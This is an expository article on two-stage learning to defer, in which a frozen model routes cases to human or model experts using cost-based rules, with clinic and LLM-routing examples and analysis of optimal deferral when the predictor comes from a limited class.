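# Two-stage learning to defer with several experts

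## Deferring to experts: the problem and its vocabulary

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between a trained model and other decision-makers, which may be people or other models. A model here is a program fitted to past examples that returns an answer for a new one. For each new case, a learned rule picks one decision-maker to answer. The technique suits work where the model does well on most cases but not all, and where better answers require more money, time or computation. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators screen the rest. In other applications, the alternative is a larger, slower model, and the aim is to use it only where it helps.

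### A clinic with three agents

A clinic might use a diagnostic model to label photographs of skin lesions "melanoma" or "harmless". For each photograph, the clinic can accept the model's label or send the patient to a general doctor or a dermatologist. Only one of the three gives the diagnosis. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes learning to defer as this kind of mutually exclusive choice and distinguishes it from designs in which a human always decides and the software controls only what information the human sees.

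The photograph is the input, $x$, and the correct diagnosis is the true answer, $y$. The model is the *base predictor*, $g$. The two doctors are the *experts*, $m_1$ and $m_2$; in general there are $J$ of them. The $J+1$ *agents* are the base predictor, numbered 0, and the experts, numbered 1 to $J$. The *deferral rule*, $r$, takes the input and returns the number of one agent. If $r(x)=0$, the system keeps the model's label, and if $r(x)=2$, it sends the patient to the dermatologist. Many papers call this rule a rejector or a router.

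Every agent has a *cost* on every case, $c_j$ for agent $j$. It consists of the agent's error plus, for an expert, a *consultation fee* $\beta_j$, the fixed charge for asking. Let a wrong diagnosis count as 1 and a correct one as 0. Then

$$c_0 = 1[g(x)\neq y], \qquad c_j = 1[m_j(x)\neq y] + \beta_j \quad \text{for } j = 1,\dots,J,$$

where $1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the general doctor's fee is 0.05 and the dermatologist's 0.20. Fees and errors share one scale, so a fee of 0.20 means that the clinic regards five visits to the dermatologist as being as bad as one wrong diagnosis.

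If a patient has a melanoma that the model and the general doctor would both call harmless but the dermatologist would recognise, the costs are $c_0=1$, $c_1=1.05$ and $c_2=0.20$. For a patient with a harmless mole that all three would judge correctly, the costs are 0, 0.05 and 0.20.

The *deferral loss* is the cost of the agent that the rule picks. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, write it as a sum over all agents:

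$$\ell_{\text{def}}(r,x,y) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j \, 1[r(x)=j].$$

The rule picks exactly one agent, so only one indicator equals 1 and every other term drops out. For the melanoma patient, the deferral loss is 1 if the rule keeps the case with the model, 1.05 if it chooses the general doctor and 0.20 if it chooses the dermatologist. The definition requires only that the costs stay below some fixed bound. It leaves open how to measure the error, so a task with numerical answers can use the distance from the true number instead of counting right and wrong answers.

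### The best possible rule and the best available one

A *loss* scores one decision on one case, and lower is better. A deferral rule has to serve all the clinic's patients, so developers judge it by its *expected loss*, or *risk*, which is its average loss over the whole population of cases, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody knows the risk exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample of past cases for which they have the true diagnosis and each agent's answer.

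The rule has to choose before anyone knows the true diagnosis. It cannot look up which agent is right about this patient; at most it can reflect which agent tends to be cheapest on photographs like this one. Suppose the clinic receives three kinds of photograph, in equal numbers, with these expected costs (error rate plus fee):

| Photograph | Model | General doctor | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
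| Clear picture of a dark mole | 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 |
| Blurred picture | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 |
| Lesion without pigment | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

Leaving everything to the model costs about 0.27 per patient on average. Sending everyone to the general doctor costs 0.21, and sending everyone to the dermatologist 0.23. A rule that keeps the clear pictures with the model, sends the blurred ones to the general doctor and the unpigmented lesions to the dermatologist costs about 0.17. If the kind of photograph is all that the input reveals, no rule can do better. Such a rule is *Bayes-optimal*: it has the lowest expected cost that any function of the input could reach. For a given base predictor and given experts it is

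$$r^{B}(x) = \arg\min_{j \in \{0,\dots,J\}} \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid x],$$

the agent with the smallest expected cost given the input. Bayes-optimal does not mean free of error. Of the remaining 0.17, part is fees and part is mistakes that the photographs give no means of foreseeing.

A learning algorithm looks for a good function within a set that its designers fix beforehand, such as all linear functions or all neural networks of a certain shape. This set is the *hypothesis class*. Suppose the clinic's software gives each photograph a score for how unusual it is, lowest for the clear pictures and highest for the unpigmented lesions. Suppose also that the class contains only rules with a single cut-off, where the model handles everything below it and one fixed doctor handles everything above. The best rule in the class, called the *best-in-class* rule, leaves the clear pictures to the model and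 sends the rest to the dermatologist, at an average cost of 0.19. More data would not close the gap between 0.19 and the Bayes-optimal rule's 0.17, because the Bayes-optimal rule needs two cut-offs.

### Why training needs a substitute for the deferral loss

In most systems, a function gives each agent $j$ a score $r(x,j)$, and the rule assigns the case to the agent with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a neural network may have millions of them. Training programs usually set the parameters by gradient descent. The program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

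Gradient descent makes no progress on the deferral loss. For the melanoma patient, suppose the scores are 1.2 for the model, 0.9 for the general doctor and 0.4 for the dermatologist. The model gets the case and the loss is 1. Raising the dermatologist's score to 0.5 would be a step in the right direction, but the model would still have the highest score. The loss stays at 1 until the dermatologist's score passes 1.2, where it drops abruptly to 0.20. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Other search methods do not make the problem easy either. Mozannar and Sontag describe the loss as computationally hard to optimise and non-convex, meaning that it lacks the single bowl shape in which every downhill path leads to the bottom.

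Researchers therefore train by minimising a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that replaces the deferral loss. A simple one turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by dividing each agent's $e^{r(x,j)}$ by the sum of these terms over all agents. The surrogate loss is the negative logarithm of the share of the agent with the lowest deferral loss. Raising the dermatologist's score from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the dermatologist's share from 0.205 to 0.222 and reduces the surrogate loss from 1.58 to 1.51. Because the loss now reflects this small improvement, gradient descent can build on it.

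A model can do well on the surrogate loss but poorly on the deferral loss it replaces. Much of the theory of deferral concerns when this can happen. The oldest safeguard is *Bayes-consistency*, the property that driving the surrogate loss to its minimum over all functions also minimises the deferral loss. This guarantee applies only to minimisation over all functions, but in practice training is limited to a hypothesis class.

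### From rejecting to deferring

Models that may decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970 papers, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based version of the problem, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed loss $c$ to a rejection. A model that gives the most likely label is wrong with probability $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$, so it should reject whenever this probability exceeds $c$. At $c=0.2$, it answers only if it is at least 80 percent sure. This rule does not account for what happens to a case after it is rejected.

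Chow's rule rejects an input when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and it is optimal when the model's probabilities are the true ones. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, showed how it can fail when the predictor comes from a limited class. In their example the inputs lie on a line, and the best available predictor switches from one label to the other at a point $\theta$. Its confidence grows with the distance from $\theta$, so a confidence threshold can reject only a band centred on $\theta$. But the inputs that should be rejected are all those to the left of a certain point, and any band, however wide, leaves out the ones far to the left. They instead learned a separate rejection function alongside the predictor. They allowed the cost of rejection to vary with the input but took it as constant for most of the analysis, and it never depended on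 the true label. They noted that with two labels there is no reason to reject if the cost is one half or more, since a random guess does no worse.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" and replaced the constant cost of rejection with the loss of whoever takes over the case. It also uses melanoma as an example. If a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, a rejection rule would pass such cases on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the uncertain model. In the clinic above, suppose the dermatologist is away and the general doctor misjudges 45 percent of unpigmented lesions. A rejection rule with $c=0.25$ hands these cases over because the model's error rate of 0.40 is above 0.25, and the expected cost rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A rejection rule can also keep cases it should defer. If an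 expert is nearly infallible and cheap to consult, deferring can lower the expected cost even on cases where the model is fairly confident.

With a single expert, the two losses differ in one term:

$$\text{rejection:}\quad 1[g(x)\neq y]\,1[r(x)=0] + c\,1[r(x)=1]$$

$$\text{deferral:}\quad 1[g(x)\neq y]\,1[r(x)=0] + \big(1[m_1(x)\neq y]+\beta_1\big)\,1[r(x)=1]$$

The designer sets the cost of rejecting as a fixed number before training, whereas the cost of deferring depends on the input and the true answer, because the expert may be right or wrong. Madras and colleagues proved that the two problems coincide, given a suitable fee, when the expert's loss is the same on every case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) therefore treats rejection as deferral to one expert with a constant cost.

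The deferral rule depends only on $x$, and given $x$ the expert's expected cost is $P(m_1(x)\neq y\mid x)+\beta_1$, which is a function of the input alone. The optimal rule compares the model's chance of error with this function, much as Chow's rule compares it with $c$. But the learner is not given this function and has to estimate it from cases that record both the true answer and the expert's. This makes deferral a harder learning problem than rejection, and it needs more data.

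Mozannar and Sontag let the expert's cost depend on the input, the true answer and the expert's own answer. They also allowed for experts with information the model lacks, such as a doctor with access to a patient's history. When errors are the only cost and the predictor is optimal, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their surrogate loss was the first Bayes-consistent one for deferral with more than two classes.

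Earlier theory had mostly dealt with one expert. With several experts, a deferral rule must determine both when to defer and to whom. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended the rule's output from a yes or no to the numbers 0 to $J$ and derived the first Bayes-consistent surrogate losses for this setting. They also proved that an earlier method for teams of experts, which learned a weight for each team member, was not Bayes-consistent.

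All these methods from 2016 onwards can train the predictor together with the deferral rule, but that requires being able to train the predictor, which is often unrealistic with a large language model. In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted the deferral rule after the base model in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, partly because joint training worked poorly when deferring to the expert carried a penalty. A year later, Mao, Mohri and colleagues developed surrogate losses for several experts and an existing predictor in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. They noted that retraining such a predictor along with a deferral rule could take weeks or months. The second stage of their method trains only the rule and leaves the predictor unchanged.

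## How a two-stage system separates prediction from deferral

A two-stage system trains its predictor as if nobody else could answer, and only afterwards learns when to use it.

### The procedure step by step

The first stage is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't involve the experts. Developers train the base predictor $g$ on labelled examples by minimising a standard loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that $g$ gives to the correct answer. They then freeze $g$, so its parameters no longer change. Often they can skip the training because a suitable model already exists. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) add in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that the training data may be private, so outsiders can obtain only the finished model.

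The second stage needs labelled cases with an answer from every agent. In the clinic, the developers collect photographs with a confirmed diagnosis, run the model on them and ask both doctors to diagnose each one. With fees of 0.05 and 0.20, three such records might look like this:

| True diagnosis | Model | General doctor | Dermatologist | $c_0$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | melanoma | harmless | harmless | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
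| melanoma | melanoma | harmless | melanoma | 0 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| melanoma | harmless | harmless | harmless | 1 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The developers then fit the deferral rule $r$ to the photographs and the three cost columns by minimising a surrogate loss. In the last record every agent, including the model, is wrong, so choosing the model has the lowest cost.

These cases should be ones $g$ was not trained on. A large network can memorise its training examples, and $c_0$ would then be close to zero on all of them, which would train $r$ to keep every case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted their deferral rules on held-out data in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*.

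When a new photograph arrives, the system computes $r(x)$ and calls only the agent it selects. The rule takes the photograph as input, not the doctors' answers. Developers pay for all the answers once to build the training records, but if the rule needed them at run time, the system would have to pay every fee before deciding whether any consultation was worthwhile. The rule may use the output of $g$, which is a function of $x$ because $g$ is frozen, if running $g$ on every case is practical. The rules that Jitkrittum and colleagues trained took only the first model's class probabilities as input.

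The separation also limits the work when something changes. If a fee changes, the developers recompute the costs from the stored answers and refit $r$. If a new dermatologist joins, they collect that doctor's diagnoses, replace one cost column and refit $r$, while $g$ stays as it is. If they replace $g$, they run the new version on the labelled photographs and refit $r$, but the doctors don't need to diagnose the photographs again. If they skip the refit and the new $g$ has become good at unpigmented lesions, the old rule will keep sending those lesions to the dermatologist at 0.20 each.

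Mao and colleagues tried the procedure on small image classifiers. A shallow network served as the base predictor, another of the same size as the deferral rule, and three deeper networks as the experts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predictor alone was right 70.56 percent of the time. Without fees, the system reached 72.63 percent with one expert, 75.84 with two and 77.68 with three. With fees between 0.30 and 0.34, three experts raised accuracy only to 72.42 percent. One would expect a smaller gain when the fee for consulting an expert is about a third of the penalty for an error.

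### Two ways to write the deferral rule

Mao and colleagues define the rule in two forms. In the *score-based* form, the predictor gives every label $y$ a score $g(x,y)$ and returns the label with the highest one. The second stage adds one score per expert, $r(x,1),\dots,r(x,J)$, and sets these against the predictor's top score:

$$r(x,0)=\max_{y} g(x,y), \qquad r(x)=\arg\max_{j\in\{0,\dots,J\}} r(x,j).$$

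Training adjusts only the expert scores, because freezing $g$ also fixes $r(x,0)$.

The other form, which the literature calls *predictor-rejector*, uses a separate function with $J$ outputs, $r_1(x),\dots,r_J(x)$. It fixes the predictor's score at $r_0(x)=0$, and the smallest score wins:

$$r(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_{j\geq 1} r_j(x) > 0,\\ \arg\min_{j\geq 1} r_j(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

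Suppose the diagnostic model gives "melanoma" a score of 2.1 and "harmless" 0.4, and the score-based rule gives the general doctor 1.5 and the dermatologist 2.6. The dermatologist has the highest score and gets the case. The separate function makes the same choice if its scores are the model's top score minus each expert's score, which gives $2.1-1.5=0.6$ for the general doctor and $2.1-2.6=-0.5$ for the dermatologist. In general, setting $r_j(x)=\max_y g(x,y)-r(x,j)$ turns a score-based rule into a separate function that makes the same decisions, apart from ties.

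The two forms can therefore express the same rules if any function is allowed, but they differ in practice. A score-based system has to run $g$ on every input to get its top score, which costs little if $g$ is a small first model but wastes money if $g$ is the expensive one. With a separate function, the system can choose an agent before running any of them. The expert scores in the score-based form must also follow the scale of $g$, whose top score might be 2 on one photograph and 9 on another for reasons unrelated to the doctors. If the hypothesis class for the expert scores is small, it may contain no function that matches these changes in scale.

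### The predictor as one more expert

Once $g$ is frozen, it differs little from the experts, which are also fixed, so Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) count it as one of them. Their $n_e$ experts are the $J+1$ agents here, and their two-stage loss is the deferral loss $\ell_{\text{def}}$ with the indices shifted up by one. In their version, training adjusts all $J+1$ scores, including the predictor's, and the agent with the highest score handles the input.

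The additional score gives little extra flexibility. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice, so we can subtract the predictor's score from all of them to set it to zero. Linear scores remain linear after this subtraction, so a linear rule that fixes the predictor's score at zero can make the same choices.

Seen this way, deferral is a classification problem in which the classes are agents and each choice has its own cost. It is then natural to include a fee for using the predictor too. Cortes and colleagues give every model in the pool a cost equal to its error plus a fee, so in the notation used here, $c_0 = 1[g(x)\neq y]+\beta_0$. This suits a collection of language models, where none is the obvious default and even the smallest costs something to run.

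### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

A much simpler system would need no second stage. Like Chow's rule, it could defer whenever the model's *confidence*, the highest probability it gives to any label, is below some threshold. This can fail even if the confidence is perfectly accurate. Take three equally common inputs, two experts and a fee of 0.05 for each expert:

| Input | Model: chance of being right | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expected cost: model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
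|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The best rule sends A to expert 1 and leaves B and C with the model, at an average cost of $(0.15+0.30+0.45)/3=0.30$. Never deferring costs 0.35. A rule that defers to expert 1 whenever the confidence is below 0.6 sends away only C, where the model is least confident but still better than both experts. This rule costs $(0.30+0.30+0.55)/3\approx 0.383$, which is worse than never deferring.

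No other threshold improves on never deferring. The model is equally confident on A and B, so any threshold that defers A also defers B and C. Sending all three to expert 1 gives an average loss of about 0.417. Even if an oracle picked the better expert for each input, the average would be 0.383.

Jitkrittum and colleagues derived the general condition for one expert. They studied *cascades* of two already trained models, in which a model that takes little compute runs first and a rule decides whether to call one that takes more. The Bayes-optimal rule defers when the expected gain in accuracy, $P(m_1(x)=y\mid x)-P(g(x)=y\mid x)$, exceeds the fee. A threshold on the model's confidence uses only the second probability. They proved that it achieves the same trade-off between accuracy and number of deferrals if the inputs have the same order when ranked by the model's chance of being right as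 when ranked by its advantage over the expert. The orders differ in the example, where the model's confidence is lowest on C but its advantage over expert 1 is lowest on A.

The condition holds when the expert is equally reliable on every input. Chow's rule covers one such case, an expert that never errs, but the condition fails when the expert is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this by pairing a small classifier for all the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a larger network trained on dogs and only a fraction of the other images. When the larger network was trained on all the images, learned rules barely improved on the threshold. As the fraction of non-dog images shrank, the threshold deferred more and more images that the larger network could not label, while learned rules deferred mainly dogs.

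Wrong labels caused a similar failure. When the researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another image set, both models did badly on those classes. The threshold sent such images to the larger model even though it did no better on them, whereas the learned rules kept them with the smaller model. The learned rules also did better than the threshold when some classes were rare in training but common in testing, because the larger model was better at classifying the rare ones.

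A learned rule can help only if the expert's errors are predictable from the input. In one version of the dog experiment, the specialist's training data included 8 percent of the non-dog images, which made its errors harder to predict. A rule with two small hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, fitted the training cases well but failed on new ones. The threshold is safer when the expert is about equally good on all inputs, or when its errors follow no pattern that the rule can learn.

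### A question-answering system

Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, built a two-stage system for *extractive question answering*, which means answering a question by marking the start and end words of a passage in a text. Agent 0 is Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model small enough for a phone. The researchers used it as released and prompted it with a few worked examples. They trained the two experts, ALBERT-Base and ALBERT-XXL, for this task, and these would run on a server. Both experts are better at the task than the Llama model, though they have far fewer parameters.

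The table lists each model's size, its computation per input in billions of operations, and the percentage of its answers that exactly match the reference on three standard test sets. Llama-3-8B, a larger relative of agent 0, serves only for comparison.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | SQuADv1 | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (agent 0) | 1,240 | 373.66 | 49.93 | 35.00 | 41.30 |
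| ALBERT-Base (expert 1) | 11.1 | 32.68 | 84.20 | 77.10 | 86.63 |
| ALBERT-XXL (expert 2) | 206 | 928.08 | 89.37 | 84.07 | 91.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8,030 | 2,680.06 | 67.80 | 59.47 | 48.47 |

The deferral rule is a version of TinyBERT, a compact text model, with 4.39 million parameters, about 0.35 percent as many as agent 0. It reads the question and the passage, which takes a negligible 0.15 billion operations. An answer has a start and an end, so the rule gives each agent a separate score for each. During training, the start and end also have separate penalties. At run time, the system adds each agent's two scores and sends the whole question to the agent with the highest total, so only that agent runs. A vote among all three agents would take 1,334 billion operations per question.

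ALBERT-XXL needs about 28 times as much computation as ALBERT-Base, but the researchers divided this ratio by 20, so the penalty for using ALBERT-XXL is only 1.42 times the penalty for using ALBERT-Base. They note that an operator could base the penalties on delay or money instead.

At every fee tested, the learned rule had a much lower deferral loss than random allocation, and raising the fees shifted questions towards agents with lower fees. The system was about as accurate as Llama-3-8B and needed at most a quarter of the computation per point of accuracy. This is a weak test of routing, because sending every SQuADv1 question to ALBERT-Base also passes it, with 84.2 percent exact matches and about a hundredth of Llama-3-8B's computation per point. The reason to keep the Llama model is that it is already on the device and can do other work, an advantage that only the fees can represent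 in the deferral loss.

Montreuil and colleagues also compared their rule with three routers from earlier work, using ALBERT-Base as the predictor and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee, all four scored 84.2 percent on SQuADv1, the same as ALBERT-Base alone, whereas always deferring would have reached about 89. With a fee of 0.25, their rule had a ratio of accuracy to cost of 12.16, against about 3.4 for the others, and with a fee of 0.5 it had 3.04 against 1.68. The ratio does not show how much accuracy the learned rule gave up to save on consultations.

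### Routing between language models

A language-model *router* picks one model from a pool for each query, usually to save money. This is deferral with language models as the agents, and many routers learn from the same kind of record as the two-stage procedure. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) defines the problem by a right-or-wrong label and a price for every model on every query, which amounts to the two-stage procedure's cost table. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) describes the typical training, in which the router learns from past queries and results to estimate each model's chance of being right.

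*Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) gives the standard way to turn such estimates into a choice. Let $\hat p_j(x)$ be the estimated chance that model $j$ answers correctly and $k_j(x)$ its price on a scale from 0 to 1. The router picks the model with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,\hat p_j(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-k_j(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of quality. For $\alpha>0$, dividing by $\alpha$ and dropping the constants shows that this is the same as picking the lowest value of

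$$\big(1-\hat p_j(x)\big) + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,k_j(x).$$

This is an expected error plus a fee, so the router applies the Bayes-optimal deferral rule to estimated probabilities. At $\alpha=0.8$, the most expensive model's fee is 0.25. *LLMRank* (2025) likewise picks the model with the highest predicted utility and lets the operator adjust the weight on cost.

Such routers estimate how good each model is and then compare the estimates, whereas two-stage deferral learns the choice directly. Cortes and colleagues applied two-stage deferral to language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They found that the earlier method of Mao and colleagues overused the expensive generalist models. Their method, which corrects for the dominance of one agent, sent more questions to models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

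Learning from costs also helps when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with a small model that succeeds on a query with probability 0.60, a medium one with probability 0.90, and an operator who wants at least 0.85. If the developers try each model once and label the query with the cheapest one that succeeded, the label will be "small" 60 percent of the time, and a router trained to predict it will choose the small model. Averaging the recorded costs over many similar queries gives expected errors of 0.40 and 0.10, so the router will choose the medium model unless its fee is at least 0.30 higher. How often this matters depends on the task. For *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for queries that require software tools, 78 to 90 percent of each model's outcomes stayed the same over 20 runs.

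Other routers learn from different signals. RouteLLM, a 2024 system, learns from human preferences between the answers of a strong and a weak model. A preference shows which answer a person liked better but not whether both were wrong, so it cannot supply the separate costs $c_0$ and $c_1$. RouteLLM's routers transfer to new pairs of models without retraining, though less well when the quality gap between the new models follows a different pattern. FrugalGPT is a cascade, which calls models in turn and stops when an answer seems reliable enough. UniRoute is closer to learning from costs. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), it represents each model by its errors on a set of representative prompts, so it can send queries to new models without retraining the router. *Federate the Router* (2026) lists further designs that rely on task tags or estimates of query difficulty.

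Commercial routers have done poorly in independent tests. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. For each setting they built a baseline that ignored the query and chose at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in proportions that gave the same average cost as the router. None of the routers beat it. They trailed by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and only the smallest deficit, for a router fitted to the researchers' own training data, was within the margin of error. These results don't directly test two-stage deferral, because the makers do not necessarily train their routers on per-agent costs. But Wang and colleagues point out that in 2024 the developers of RouterBench, a public test set for routers, had found the same for learned routers.

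Part of the dispute is about what a router should optimise. On the hardest queries both models usually fail, so a rule that minimises error plus fee keeps those queries with the cheap model, as in the clinic record where every agent was wrong. Wang and colleagues consider this undesirable because users would want such queries sent to the stronger model, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement about what users value. A designer who agrees with them would have to change the costs, since the rule already minimises the deferral loss.

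The pool of models leaves little room for improvement. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less. Even a router that knew the true difficulty of every query gained at most one point from having more than two models. Wang and colleagues also looked for specialisation, such as one model being better at mathematics and another at law, and found too little to exploit. In the three-input example, by contrast, the whole saving comes from input A, where expert 1 is much better than the model despite being worse on B and C. SPROUT, an older and more mixed collection of models, has that kind of variety, and choosing a model by the type of query worked better there than choosing by difficulty.

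## The best achievable cost when the base predictor comes from a limited class

The second stage does not change the predictor $g$. A deferral rule can send cases to an expert when $g$ is likely to be wrong, but it cannot correct $g$, so the lowest cost the system can reach depends on how $g$ is chosen. One version of this minimum fixes $g$ in advance and optimizes only the deferral rule, while a second optimizes both together. A third, common in proofs, allows a different predictor at every input. The three can differ widely when $g$ comes from a small hypothesis class $\mathcal G$, and some papers on two-stage deferral write down one while discussing another.

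### The optimal rule for a frozen predictor

Suppose $g$ is frozen and the deferral rule may be any function of the input. The expected deferral loss is an average over pairs of an input and a true answer. It can be taken in two steps, first over the answers that may occur with a given $x$ and then over $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{def}}] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{J} \mathbb{E}[c_j\mid x]\;1[r(x)=j]\Big].$$

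The indicator stays outside the inner average because $r(x)$ is the same whatever the true answer turns out to be. The sum is the expected cost of the chosen agent, which is at least the smallest of the $J+1$ expected costs at $x$. Picking the agent with that smallest cost reaches the limit at $x$. What the rule does at one input places no constraint on what it does at another, so a single rule can reach the limit at every input. This is the Bayes-optimal rule $r^B$ of the clinic example. Its cost is

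$$V(g) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min\{C_g(x),\, e(x)\}\big],$$

where $C_g(x)=\mathbb{E}[c_0\mid x]$ is the expected cost of the predictor $g$ at $x$, and $e(x)=\min_{j\geq 1}\mathbb{E}[c_j\mid x]$ is that of the cheapest expert, fee included. If two agents tie, either choice gives the same cost.

With one expert, this is the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived for cascades, which defers if the expert's expected advantage is at least the fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states it for any measure of error. The fee acts only as a threshold, so raising it defers fewer inputs but doesn't change their ranking.

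Soen and colleagues also derive this rule by reweighting the population of inputs towards those where the model does well. They give each $x$ a weight proportional to $e^{-C_g(x)/\gamma}$, where $\gamma>0$ controls the strength of the reweighting. They do the same for the expert, using its expected error without the fee, and defer where the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's falls below a threshold. The logarithm of this ratio is, up to a constant and the factor $\gamma$, the difference between the two expected errors, so for every fee some threshold gives the optimal rule. With several experts there is one difference per expert, and a single ranking of the inputs no longer determines who handles each input.

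A small example shows what freezing $g$ can cost. It is invented, and its figures are plain arithmetic rather than results from a published experiment. The inputs fall into two regions. Region A holds 60 percent of the cases, all with the true label 1, and region B holds the other 40 percent, all with the label 0. The class $\mathcal G$ contains two predictors, "always 1" and "always 0". There is one expert, who charges no fee, is always right in region A and is right half the time in region B. The expected costs are then error rates:

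| Region | Share | True label | "Always 1" | "Always 0" | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

No one would deploy either predictor, but in larger classes too, a change that improves $g$ in one region can make it worse in another.

The first stage compares the predictors on all cases. "Always 1" is wrong on 40 percent of them and "always 0" on 60 percent, so it picks "always 1". With that predictor frozen, the predictor and the expert are equally good in region A, but in region B the expert's average cost is 0.5 and the predictor's is 1. The optimal rule therefore sends region B to the expert, and the system's average cost is $0.6\times 0+0.4\times 0.5=0.2$.

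If the developers had frozen "always 0" instead, the optimal rule would send region A to the expert and keep region B for the model. Neither makes errors in its region, so the cost would be 0. The less accurate predictor makes the better system because its errors all fall where the expert is reliable. The first stage uses no information about the expert, so nothing in it favours that predictor.

With a fee $\beta$ of at most 0.5 for consulting the expert, the system built on "always 1" costs $0.4\,(0.5+\beta)$ and the one built on "always 0" costs $0.6\,\beta$. Above 0.5, the "always 1" system stops consulting the expert and costs 0.4 whatever the fee. "Always 0" remains the better choice until the fee reaches 2/3. So for fees between 0.5 and 2/3, developers who had frozen "always 1" would not use the expert at all, although a system that combined "always 0" with the same expert would have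 a lower cost.

### A rule with an infimum in it

Montreuil and colleagues state the optimal rule for their two-stage system in a different form. In the notation used here, the model keeps the case if

$$\inf_{g\in\mathcal G} C_g(x)\;\leq\;e(x),$$

and otherwise the cheapest expert gets it.

The infimum is the lowest expected cost that predictors in $\mathcal G$ can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, at $x$. It appears because the proof fixes one input and minimises over $g$ and $r$ together, which is correct for a single input. But the paper describes $g$ as already trained, and its explanation of the lemma says that the model keeps the case "whenever its expected cost is lower than that of any expert". That rule is for a frozen predictor, and it uses $C_g(x)$ where the formula uses the infimum.

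The formula does badly when applied literally to the frozen predictor "always 1". The infimum is 0 in both regions, but "always 1" attains it in region A and "always 0", which is not available to the system, attains it in region B. The rule therefore keeps every case, including the tied ones in region A, and "always 1" gets all of region B wrong. The cost is 0.4, twice that of the optimal rule and the same as having no expert.

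The formula is right in two situations. One is when $\mathcal G$ contains nothing but the frozen predictor, since an infimum over a single function is that function's own cost. The other is when $\mathcal G$ contains every function and $g$ is the best of them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives the rule for this case when errors are the only cost. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that label $k$ is correct at $x$, and $\alpha_j(x)$ the probability that expert $j$ is right. The system keeps the case if

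$$\max_k \eta_k(x)\;\geq\;\max_{j\geq 1}\alpha_j(x),$$

and otherwise sends it to the expert most likely to be right. The optimal unrestricted predictor returns the most likely label everywhere, so its error at $x$ is exactly $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$ and the infimum is also the actual cost. For a frozen $g$ from a limited class, the left side has to be the probability of the label that $g$ really returns. In region B the most likely label has probability 1, while the label that "always 1" returns has probability 0.

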